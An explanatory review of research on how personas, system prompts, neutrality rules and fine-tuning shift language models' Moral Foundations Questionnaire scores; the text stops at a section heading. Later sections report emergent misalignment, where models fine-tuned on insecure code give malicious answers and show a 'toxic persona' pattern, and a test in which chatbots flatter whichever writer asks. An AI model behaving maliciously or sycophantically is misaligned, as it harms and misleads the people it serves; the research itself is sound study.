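A longer description might work better if it came from a real person's own words. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* with 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They collected interviews, news articles and annual reports, and used text-analysis software to score each executive's moral foundations from 0 to 10.

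They then made four personas of each executive, each from different information, and gave every persona the MFQ-30. They measured accuracy by how well the personas' questionnaire scores correlated with the scores from the texts across the 25 executives.

| Information given to the model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and career details | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
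| The executive's texts | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Foundation scores and demographic details | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Foundation scores and texts | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

With 25 executives, a correlation needs to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Demographic details and texts never produced a correlation that high on their own. Personas with foundation scores and demographic details did on every foundation except authority. Adding the texts to the foundation scores seems to have made the match worse.

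The executives never took the questionnaire, so these correlations do not show that any persona resembled its executive. The researchers judged the best personas against the same scores they had given those personas, so the correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 show that the model could partly turn a supplied moral profile into matching answers. If the software misread the executives' texts, the personas built from those texts could even be closer to the executives' real views. The weak result for demographic details is unsurprising, since people who run drug companies may not differ much in education or career.

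The usual preference for care and fairness remained in every version. On a ten-point scale, the personas scored 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than the text analysis on these two foundations, but within 0.8 points of it on purity.

Garzon-Vico and colleagues made 181 virtual executives from foundation scores and demographic details, and compared them with 307 people on dilemmas about killing one person to save several. People with higher care scores were less willing to accept the killing, with a correlation of −0.21. Among the virtual executives, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.00, depending on the prompt. A persona can therefore reproduce part of a moral profile on the questionnaire even if that profile isn't related to its judgments the way it is in people.

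### Which details matter

The persona details that move the scores most are those closest to the questionnaire's questions. The clearest example on the MFQ-2 comes from Greco and colleagues, who searched for the smallest set of attitudes that could predict their characters' score on each foundation. National pride was enough for loyalty, and religiosity was enough for purity. Authority needed five attitudes, including religiosity and views on raising children. None of the sets included how politically active a character was.

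This also helps explain why some life stories have large effects. The Pew-based biographies of liberals and conservatives, for example, included religion. Length alone does not explain the effects, because the executives' texts were much longer but had no consistent effect in the expected direction.

Religion is a demographic detail that also implies values, so it may well affect the scores more than age or income does. Lee and colleagues' personas included both kinds of detail, but the published averages combine all the personas in a set. Averaging the religious and nonreligious personas separately might reveal a difference.

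The effect of occupation is unknown. The random personas, the Pew-based biographies and Greco and colleagues' characters all had jobs, but their other details varied along with the job. A direct test would change only the job in a description, for example from nurse to soldier or banker, and compare the foundation scores.

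## Do system prompts that assign no identity also change the scores?

System prompts that assign no identity can change the scores, but it is unclear by how much. No published study appears to have given the MFQ to the same model with an empty system prompt, a generic assistant prompt and the prompt of a real chatbot. The closest recent evidence, from political tests, personality questionnaires and moral disputes, suggests that small changes to a generic role have little effect, while instructions about values or neutrality can change the answers considerably.

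Added text that gives the model no identity comes in four kinds:

- unrelated context, such as a passage from a book
- a generic role, such as "You are a helpful assistant"
- an instruction to weigh certain values, such as "You care about justice"
- rules about format or neutrality, such as an instruction to answer only with a number or to stay balanced on political questions

### Book dialogues and value statements

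The only direct tests with the MFQ-30 are old. Abdulhai and colleagues took 50 random dialogues from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and placed each one before the questionnaire. The scores stayed fairly stable. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly varied across dialogues, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall. The paper reports these results only as graphs, without variances.

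An appendix lists standard deviations for DaVinci2's answers to the first ten questions, but not which experiment they come from. They range from 0.45 to 1.17 and average 0.69. The temperature was 0, so the model should have given nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, and most of this variation probably comes from changes to other text in the prompt. In the standard test, what changed between runs was the rating in the example answer ("The sky is blue"). An irrelevant example may therefore have moved individual ratings by more than half a point, although such changes partly cancel out in a foundation's average. DaVinci3 gave identical answers on five of the ten questions but had a standard deviation above 1 on three others.

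Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for statements that would raise one foundation as far as possible above the others in DaVinci2. They tried about 25 sentences. These worked best:

| Foundation | Most effective statement |
|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." |
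| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." |

The statements had a large effect on the scores, but not always the one their meaning suggests. The researchers had listed the purity statement among their attempts to raise authority, yet it raised purity more than "You are religious" or "You believe in purity" did. They found no statement that raised fairness without also raising care.

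The winning statements were picked using the same model and questionnaire, so the results show how far the scores can move, not how far a typical value statement would move them. Some statements also nearly answer the questionnaire items, as Greco and colleagues' descriptions of national pride did. Garzon-Vico and colleagues went furthest in this direction by building virtual executives from foundation scores.

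GPT-3 received a single block of text with no separate system prompt. Neither experiment shows how a current chat model would respond if its operator put the same sentences in a system prompt.

### Generic roles

Post-training already teaches a chat model to be a helpful assistant, so adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" may change little. No MFQ study has isolated this prompt's effect.

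The nearest test used a different generic role. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of a real participant's survey answers and compared their answers to the remaining questions with the participant's own. The basic system prompt was "You are a consistent survey respondent". Longer versions asked for a coherent personality or for answers in line with the participant's values and lifestyle. With 100 participants, the differences between these versions were small, but a prompt asking for answers that contradicted the earlier ones reduced agreement with the real participants to below chance.

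The models in that study could rely on many earlier answers, so the wording of the role had less effect. A model taking the MFQ with no persona has no such answers to follow, so the wording might matter more.

"No persona" also means different things in different studies. Haslett and colleagues kept only an instruction to reply with a number, while Shao and colleagues told the model to answer as itself. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, began their prompt with "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire". Being human is also an identity, though a very general one, and it could lead a model to answer items about its country or family that it would otherwise skip. They gave 22 models 11 personality and mental health questionnaires in Russian, but not the MFQ.

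Even a bland description of a respondent can change the scores. Andersen and Dichas gave models a description of a neutral Nordic survey respondent that didn't mention how Norwegians score. In the three models that passed their attention check, it reduced the squared Mahalanobis distance between the models' scores and the Norwegian average by 44 to 77 percent. Part of this effect may come from nationality, since the description names a region.

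### Neutrality rules

Companies often tell their chatbots to be balanced on controversial subjects. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on Claude Opus 4.7. They sent requests through the application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model directly, then repeated them with a system prompt about even-handedness that Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses on its website.

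This was a political test rather than a moral questionnaire, with 1,000 pairs of requests about matching subjects on the left and right, such as arguing that gun control is wrong and arguing that Second Amendment rights are wrong. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the answers. With the added prompt, the score for even treatment of the two sides rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, while the helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. Many answers went from fully helpful to partially helpful. Because the two changes offset each other, the average of the two scores hardly moved (from 51.8 to 51.6 percent).

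A similar rule could change an MFQ profile without changing the order of the foundations. Suppose it pulled every score halfway to the midpoint of the scale, 2.5. The average profile of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested would then have care at 3.31, fairness at 3.46, loyalty at 2.52, authority at 2.53 and purity at 2.23. The sum of the absolute differences between this profile and that of American moderates would fall from 2.2 to 0.6. The models would look like political moderates only because their answers had become more cautious. An actual neutrality rule might produce more refusals instead.

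Either outcome is plausible because the questionnaire requires a single number, without qualifications, on subjects such as chastity and the roles of men and women. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, Anthropic's April 2026 update to its chatbot's prompt added protection against "yes/no screenshot attacks on contested topics". Requesting only a rating is similar to requesting only a yes or no.

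### System prompt or user message?

The same sentence could have different effects in the system prompt and in the user message, because companies train chat models to give system prompts more authority. OpenAI's published rules rank the company's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. This lets businesses rely on a chatbot to follow their rules even when a user asks for something else.

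The ranking matters most when instructions conflict. "You are politically conservative" does not conflict with a questionnaire item, so if the prompt contains nothing else, it might matter little whether the persona is in the system prompt or the user message. But if the system prompt assigns the model the role of a neutral assistant, a conservative persona in the user message conflicts with that role. Putting the persona in the system prompt instead can replace the neutral role.

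Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, compared stating a user's demographic group in the system prompt with stating it in the user message, using six models and 50 groups. The identity belonged to the user, not to the model. When the group was stated in the user message, the message began with a sentence such as "I am a Christian", and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and software scored how negative each description was.

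For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across users. If a model's descriptions of centrists scored from 0.1 for one user to 0.8 for another, the gap would be 0.7. They averaged these gaps over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for the user message from the average for the system prompt.

| Model | System prompt minus user message |
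|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.003 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

In every model except GPT-4o Mini, identities changed the descriptions more when they were in the system prompt than in the user message, and the difference was bigger in each company's larger model than in its smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving inequality and the exploitation of workers when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user message gave the same identity.

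However, the wording changed along with the position. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could explain much of the difference. Some models also answered as members of the user's group, with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition", so the description of the user effectively became a persona.

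A clean test would move the same sentence between the system prompt and the user prompt and change nothing else. No published MFQ study seems to have done this. *Political Plasticity* (2026) manipulated political leaning in both prompts, but it used a political questionnaire.

Other survey studies differ in where they place the persona, and in many other ways. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) put the persona in the system prompt. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) put everything in a single user message, including up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Both used questions from the World Values Survey. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identified nine common ways to write a persona prompt. Some address the model directly ("You are a..."), some ask it to think of a person, and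 some imitate an interview. They either state the person's group or only hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

Persona effects from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable. Comparisons within a study are safer, such as the one between Haslett and colleagues' two nationality lines, which had the same position.

### The model and the product people use

Most researchers send the questionnaire through an API, but most people use a chatbot on a website or phone. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. Some of the text has little to do with morality, such as the current date and a rule about formatting code, which an earlier version of the page gave as examples. But the prompt also encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively, which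 could affect its answers to moral questions. The published prompt applies only to some chats with web search turned off, so copying it into the API would not fully reproduce the product.

A moral profile measured through the API may therefore differ from the chatbot's. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found such differences on other tests. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat websites. They opened a new chat for each question and turned off memory. Across nine tests, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

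One test of moral judgment used 100 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reversed who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is flattering the writer instead of judging the dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers 28.4 percentage points more often on the website than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19.0 points more often.

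System prompts do not seem to explain most of these differences. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts to API requests for five of the models, the average absolute gap between API and website scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may have run slightly different models on their websites.

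The prompts did make answers less consistent. When a model answered a question repeatedly through the API, its answers were equally correct 97.2 percent of the time without the added prompt and 95.4 percent with it, compared with 94.8 percent on the websites. MFQ scores collected through the API without a system prompt may therefore be more repeatable than scores from the websites.

The best evidence on moral foundations in actual chatbots comes from Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They typed 90 of Clifford and colleagues' short moral scenes into the public chat windows of six models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek V3, and repeated the set five times. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated fairness violations the most wrong on average (2.86) and loyalty violations the least (1.50). Low concern about loyalty is thus not limited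 to API tests. But the study had no API comparison, and the researchers told the models in the prompt that their answers should reflect consistent moral reasoning. They also report setting the temperature to 0, which consumer chat windows do not normally allow.

Fedorinina and colleagues compared seven models through the API and through chat apps, and found lower hostility scores through the API. This difference is hard to interpret because the API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chat prompt asked for an accurate one. The chat answers also came from the accounts of 15 volunteers who had used their chatbots for more than six months, in apps that can remember earlier conversations.

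Such memories are another form of added text, and they could pull a chatbot's answers toward its user's. The chatbots' scores correlated with their users' scores at 0.44 to 0.88 across 40 scales. But most people score low on some scales, such as depression, and higher on others, so a chatbot imitating an average person would also correlate with nearly every user. A better test would check whether each chatbot resembles its own user more than the other 14 users.

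Products also change over time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that one assistant's handling of political questions changed between versions, while its average position stayed the same. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist on which researchers state whether they used an API or a website. The date and full system prompt also matter for a moral profile, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions without changing the model's name.

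## How can a model's sensitivity to personas be measured?

Costa and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to personas with two numbers. Moral susceptibility (S) is how much a model's average answers differ from one persona to another. Moral robustness (R) is how consistently it answers when given the same persona and question again. Across 15 models, R varied by a factor of 33 and S by a factor of 1.6.

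Both numbers are necessary, because a difference between two personas means little if each persona's answers vary just as much from run to run. The benchmark also makes models easier to compare, because Costa and colleagues gave all 15 models the same prompts and characters, whereas studies of political, national and demographic personas mostly use their own.

### How the two scores work

The benchmark uses 100 personas, most of them a single sentence long, from a published collection of a billion synthetic descriptions. They include a retired school principal in England, a Chinese retailer who sells on eBay and a deeply religious person who wants to share their faith. Most give a job or a hobby, and few mention moral or political views. S therefore measures how a model responds to everyday characters, and it might be higher for political personas such as "a conservative".

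Each persona answers each of the 30 MFQ items ten times at temperature 0.1. For persona p and item i, μₚᵢ is the average of the ten ratings and σₚᵢ is their standard deviation. With P personas and Q items, robustness is

R = 1 / σ̄, where σ̄ = Σₚ Σᵢ σₚᵢ / (P × Q)

and susceptibility is

S = Σᵢ τᵢ / Q, where τᵢ² = Σₚ (μₚᵢ − μ̄ᵢ)² / P

Here μ̄ᵢ is the average of μₚᵢ over all personas, so τᵢ is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to item i.

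Suppose there are two personas, one item and three repetitions. Persona A answers 4, 4 and 5, and persona B answers 1, 1 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.58 for A's answers and 0 for B's. The average of these standard deviations is 0.29, so R is 1 / 0.29, or about 3.5. The personas' average answers are 4.33 and 1.00. Each is 1.67 away from their midpoint of 2.67, so S is 1.67.

Because R is an inverse, it makes small differences look large. If one of ten ratings is a point away from the other nine, the standard deviation is 0.32. The highest R in the benchmark is about 108, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.009. A model would get this score if about 3 percent of its combinations of persona and item had one such stray rating and the rest had none. The lowest R is about 3.3, which a model would get if nearly every combination had one. So even the least robust models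 mostly give the same rating when the same persona rates the same item again.

Neither score measures accuracy. A model that picked a random rating for every persona and item, and repeated that rating every time, would have an infinite R and an S of about 1.7, far above that of any of the 15 models. The models' S also can't be compared with a human baseline, because the personas do not correspond to real people who have taken the questionnaire.

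### Results for 15 models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest R, at about 108, while DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were all near 3.3. S ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 Fast was second highest at 0.92, and no other model exceeded 0.83. The text of the paper also names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model, but the paper's exact values do not support this.

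Costa and colleagues also calculate both scores for each foundation. The table shows them for purity, ordered by R.

| Model | R for purity | S for purity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147.1 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.8 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 11.9 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 9.2 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 8.3 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 0.92 |
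| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8 | 1.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.9 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.8 | 1.16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| Grok 4 | 2.4 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.2 | 0.87 |

Models from the same company mostly have similar values of R. Over all five foundations, a model's family (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok or Llama) accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R. Family accounts for 54 percent of the variation in S, but this is not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Randomly sorting 15 models into six families would account for about 36 percent of the variation on average.

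Robustness (R) and susceptibility (S) are almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so a model that gives consistent answers when a question is repeated can still respond strongly to personas. Purity is the only foundation on which more robust models tend to be less susceptible.

Personas affect the binding foundations more than care and fairness, at least in the models with published figures for all five foundations. GPT-4.1 has an S of about 0.6 on care and fairness and 0.9 to 1.0 on the binding foundations. DeepSeek V3.1 has an S of about 0.5 on care, 0.4 on fairness, and 0.9 to 1.2 on the binding foundations. This is partly because both models already rate care and fairness above 4 with no persona, so a persona can hardly raise those scores.

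In an earlier version of the study, a 2025 conference abstract, Costa and colleagues reported that S clearly depended on size, with larger models in a family being more susceptible. They also reported a correlation between R and S that was positive for some foundations and negative for others. In the current version, S rises by 0.056 with each step up in size within a product line, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and four of the five foundations show no significant correlation between R and S.

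### Temperature and missing answers

R depends heavily on temperature. If a model at temperature 1 gives a rating of 4 with probability 0.6 and a rating of 3 with probability 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.49, so R is 2.0. At temperature 0.1, the same model gives a 3 with probability of about 0.02, and R rises to 7.7. As the temperature approaches zero, R approaches infinity. S changes less, because temperature affects the scatter around a persona's average more than the average itself.

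Costa and colleagues calculated how both scores change with temperature for five OpenAI models, using the probabilities of the six digits. They checked the calculations by asking some of the smaller models each question 50 times at three higher temperatures, and the results agreed. The order of the five models by R was the same at every temperature, but the gaps between them widened as the temperature fell. The 33-fold range in R is therefore partly a result of testing at a temperature of 0.1. The calculations cover only OpenAI's models, so the other companies' models might rank differently at another temperature.

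Missing answers also affect S, because Costa and colleagues drop the personas for which a model leaves an item unrated. In an earlier version, they dropped such personas from every model's results, which removed nine of the 100.

The nine personas included a moose researcher, a science writer and a project manager learning a web design tool, and none was an objectionable character that a model might refuse to play. Two of the nine, a hardcore football fan and a skeptical statistician, are among the three personas that Costa and colleagues now single out for shifting the scores strongly, so dropping personas like these would lower S.

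Many of the invalid answers began with a phrase like "As a ..." before giving a rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible model, gave by far the most of these answers. Stating the persona first might make a model follow it more closely, which could explain some of Gemini's high S, but no one seems to have tested this.

### Does pre-training determine susceptibility?

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines R and pre-training mainly determines S. They suggest that R depends on the family because companies post-train their models differently, and that S hardly varies because companies pre-train on much the same text.

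This inference is weak because it rests on comparisons of finished models only. Models in one family usually share pre-training data as well as post-training methods, so a difference between families could come from either stage. The narrow range of S could also come from similar post-training, or from using the same personas and six-point scale for every model. With only 15 models, the test for a family effect on S could easily miss a real effect.

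The way companies run their models could also affect R. The average standard deviation of about 0.30 for DeepSeek V3 and the Grok models is surprisingly high for a temperature of 0.1. If a model gives the same rating nine times out of ten at that temperature, and a rating one point away the other time, the two ratings would have probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 1. These models' probabilities seem unlikely to be so close on the average question, so some of the variation may come from other sources, such as reasoning before the answer or small numerical differences between servers.

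A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models to choose between answers A and B, and changed one of 57 persona attributes at a time, such as whether the person likes taking risks. They did not use the MFQ.

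They measured each effect as a change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. For example, if a model chooses A with probability 0.6 for a risk-taker and 0.4 for a cautious person, the effect is 0.81. An effect twice as large would move those probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.31.

After post-training, the average persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the model. The effects generally kept the same direction, which suggests that the models had learned in pre-training which answers go with which kinds of people.

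Post-training may have caused part of the increase just by making the models more confident. Multiplying all the log odds by the same number has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and S changes only moderately with temperature. But confidence cannot explain all of the increase. In OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, yet it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

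Zhou and colleagues also predicted OLMo-3's and Qwen2.5's answers to new questions slightly better when they gave each attribute its own multiplier, but the improvement was not reliable in the other five models. A single multiplier therefore describes much of what post-training does to persona effects, especially in its later stages. In the three models with data on each stage, a single multiplier fitted the changes from preference training much better than those from supervised fine-tuning.

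A high S on the MFQ does not necessarily mean that a model's personas are realistic. In a separate comparison with American survey data, the version of a model that responded more to personas matched real people less well in six of eight cases. Adjusting the temperature almost eliminated this disadvantage, but it did not fix the models' errors about how groups differ. The models got the direction of a difference between two groups right only 57 to 70 percent of the time, and base models 54 to 70 percent, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95 percent of the time.

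Post-training may also reduce the variety of personas a model adopts on its own. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared four versions of OLMo-3, from the pre-trained model to the finished one, on 1,652 situations that called for advice. A measure of how many different personas appeared in the advice fell from 3.73 to 2.33 when GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers. The size of the decline depended on the judge, and the pre-trained model needed a different prompt format. If the decline is real, post-training can make a model's default personas less varied while also making the model respond more strongly to an assigned one.

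### What happens after training on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models trained to write code with security flaws also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Costa and Vicente measured R and S before and after this kind of training. As a control, they trained the same models on matching examples of secure code.

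In the current version of the study, insecure code raised S by 70 percent and cut R by 75 percent on average. Secure code cut R by 60 percent but left S near its original value. The table gives the results for the four models in the first version.

| Model | S: original | Secure code | Insecure code | R: original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
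| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 20.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The rise in S is specific to insecure code in the first three models, but most of the drop in R is not. Qwen3's R fell by 77 percent after training on harmless code and by 88 percent after training on insecure code. Almost any fine-tuning might make answers less repeatable.

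DeepSeek V3.1 is an exception. Its R fell by about the same amount in both conditions, and its S barely changed. The current version leaves it out of the main analysis because secure code disrupted its answers to open-ended questions almost as much as insecure code did. That is a reasonable ground, but excluding the model also strengthens the result. The first version, which included DeepSeek V3.1, reported an average rise of 55 percent in S and a fall of 65 percent in R.

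Costa and Vicente interpret the changes as "persona-model collapse", a breakdown of the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Xiao and colleagues studied a different kind of persona collapse, in which many personas give nearly the same answers. That would lower S, but here S rose. Costa and Vicente argue that the differences between personas became erratic, so an unusually high S can be as much a sign of damage as a low one.

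GPT-4o's S of 1.68 after insecure training fits this interpretation, because random ratings for each persona would produce almost exactly that value. Inconsistent answers from the same persona cannot explain such a high S, because averaging ten answers removes most of that variation and the rest would raise S by no more than about 2 percent.

But a tendency toward extreme ratings could also produce these changes. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent. Suppose the original model rates a statement 2 for one persona and 3 for another, which gives an S of 0.5. If the fine-tuned model keeps the same order but answers 0 and 5, S rises to 2.5 even though the model distinguishes the personas exactly as well as before. R would fall too, because answers that switch between 0 and 5 vary much more than answers that switch between 2 and 3.

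Comparing individual personas' scores before and after training would help separate the two explanations. If the devout characters still scored higher on purity than the secular ones, the model would mostly be exaggerating differences it already made. If the order of the personas became random, the case for collapse would be much stronger.

Extreme ratings can also keep S in the normal range when a model no longer plays its characters properly. After insecure training, 75 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's ratings were 5, up from 32 percent. When nearly every persona gets the same rating, S has little room to rise.

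### A broken model or a malicious character?

Another explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model can still play characters as well as before, but its default character has become malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this. The researchers compared models' internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several patterns associated with misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" pattern. According to Costa and Vicente, strengthening this pattern increases misalignment and suppressing it reduces misalignment.

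Costa and Vicente tested a simple version of this explanation by having the original models play eight toxic characters, such as a vindictive gossip columnist, a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. If fine-tuning on insecure code had turned the assistant into such a character, the fine-tuned model's profile with no persona should resemble the profiles of these characters. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

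| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no persona | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| After secure code, no persona | 4.68 | 4.85 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| After insecure code, no persona | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| Original, playing toxic characters | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 4.22 | 3.17 |

The toxic characters scored about 1 on care and fairness, while the model trained on insecure code still scored above 4 on both. Its other three scores rose to nearly the same level, so all five were high. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 showed similar differences between toxic role-play and training on insecure code.

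This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models weren't answering as one of these eight characters, but it doesn't exclude every malicious character. The eight descriptions almost guarantee low scores on care and fairness. The gang enforcer, for example, "thinks intimidation is admirable". A deceitful character might claim to care about suffering, fairness and everything else on the questionnaire. The models' high scores could also come from a general tendency to give high ratings, rather than from any particular character.

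Evidence from inside the models is mixed. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped how models represent personality traits, such as the Big Five, and found that the relationships between the traits stay highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with a complete breakdown of the model's ability to represent characters. But a model could represent the traits normally and still fail to use them when rating questionnaire items. Costa and Vicente point out that the "toxic persona" pattern might appear in a model whose answers have all become darker without forming a coherent character. The two explanations could both be partly right.

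### Where the differences between personas come from

The code experiments give some support to the idea that post-training affects R more than S. Training on secure code more than halved R on average but barely changed overall S. However, overall S was stable partly because opposite changes on different foundations averaged out. In GPT-4.1, training on secure code cut S from 0.60 to 0.16 on care and from 0.61 to 0.14 on fairness, but raised it from 0.97 to 1.17 on purity. The model's care and fairness scores had moved close to the maximum, which left little room for personas to differ.

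A short round of fine-tuning on insecure code more than doubled S in GPT-4o, so pre-training does not fix S permanently. This result does not show where the original value came from, because unusual training can disrupt an ability that a model learned during pre-training and that ordinary post-training leaves mostly intact. Together with the results from Zhou and colleagues, it suggests that pre-training supplies much of a model's knowledge of how different people answer, while later training can change how strongly that knowledge affects its answers.

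Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used an experiment that could test this directly. They wanted to know where models get cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They trained each combination three times because chance differences in training can also affect a model's behavior.

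Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. This result may not carry over to the MFQ, because cognitive biases are not persona effects. The same design would test Costa and colleagues' claim if it measured R and S instead of bias scores. If they are right, fine-tuning a model on the other model's instruction data should change R but leave S about the same.

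## Do the shifts reflect values or the way the model answers questionnaires?

Some of the shifts depend on the content of the questions, and others come from how a model uses a rating scale. The scores alone do not distinguish the two. In the Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas, three of the six models scored close to the human averages but failed the questionnaire's attention checks. Giving another model a persona changed whether it read the answer labels correctly.

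### Looking human without reading the questions

Andersen and Dichas tested Gemma 4, three Qwen models and two NorMistral models. Early on, they noticed that some models had human-looking averages but answered the two unscored items incoherently, so they used those items to screen models. To pass, a model had to rate the item about being good at math 3 or lower on the 1–6 scale and the item about doing good 4 or higher.

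The researchers used the digit probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to do both. They set the pass mark at 92.2 percent, the share of the Norwegian respondents who did both. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models failed. Any pass mark between 37.2 and 93.8 percent would give the same results, because no model's probability fell in that range in any condition.

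The failing models looked human because their ratings hardly depended on the item. Qwen2.5-1.5B favored the same digit for most items. The NorMistral models tended to write Norwegian prose instead of a digit, so their scores came from the probabilities of digits they would rarely have written.

Flat ratings do well because the Norwegian averages are not far from the middle of the scale. A respondent who rated all 30 items 4 would score 24 out of 36 on every foundation, within one standard deviation of the Norwegian average on each. This respondent's squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average, calculated from the published averages and correlations, is about 2.0. None of the three passing models got that close without a persona.

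### Reversing the scale

On the normal scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 6 means strong agreement. Andersen and Dichas also ran the questionnaire with the labels reversed and converted each answer back by subtracting it from 7. A model that responded only to the labels would get the same scores both times. The table shows squared distances from the Norwegian average. The midpoint is the distance after averaging the scores from the two runs.

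| Model | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Midpoint | Midpoint with Nordic persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed check | none | 1.81 |

Reversing the labels roughly halved the distance for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, although the questions were the same. Gemma 4's care score was 34.7 on the normal scale, and the midpoint between its normal and reversed scores was 33.0, which implies a reversed score of 31.3. The difference is almost 0.6 points per item, nearly as large as the gap on care between American liberals and conservatives.

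A preference for high digits would explain this, since high digits raise the scores on the normal scale and lower them on the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which run was closer to the model's real profile, so they used the midpoint between the two. The midpoint removes the bias only if the bias is equally strong in both directions.

### What the personas did

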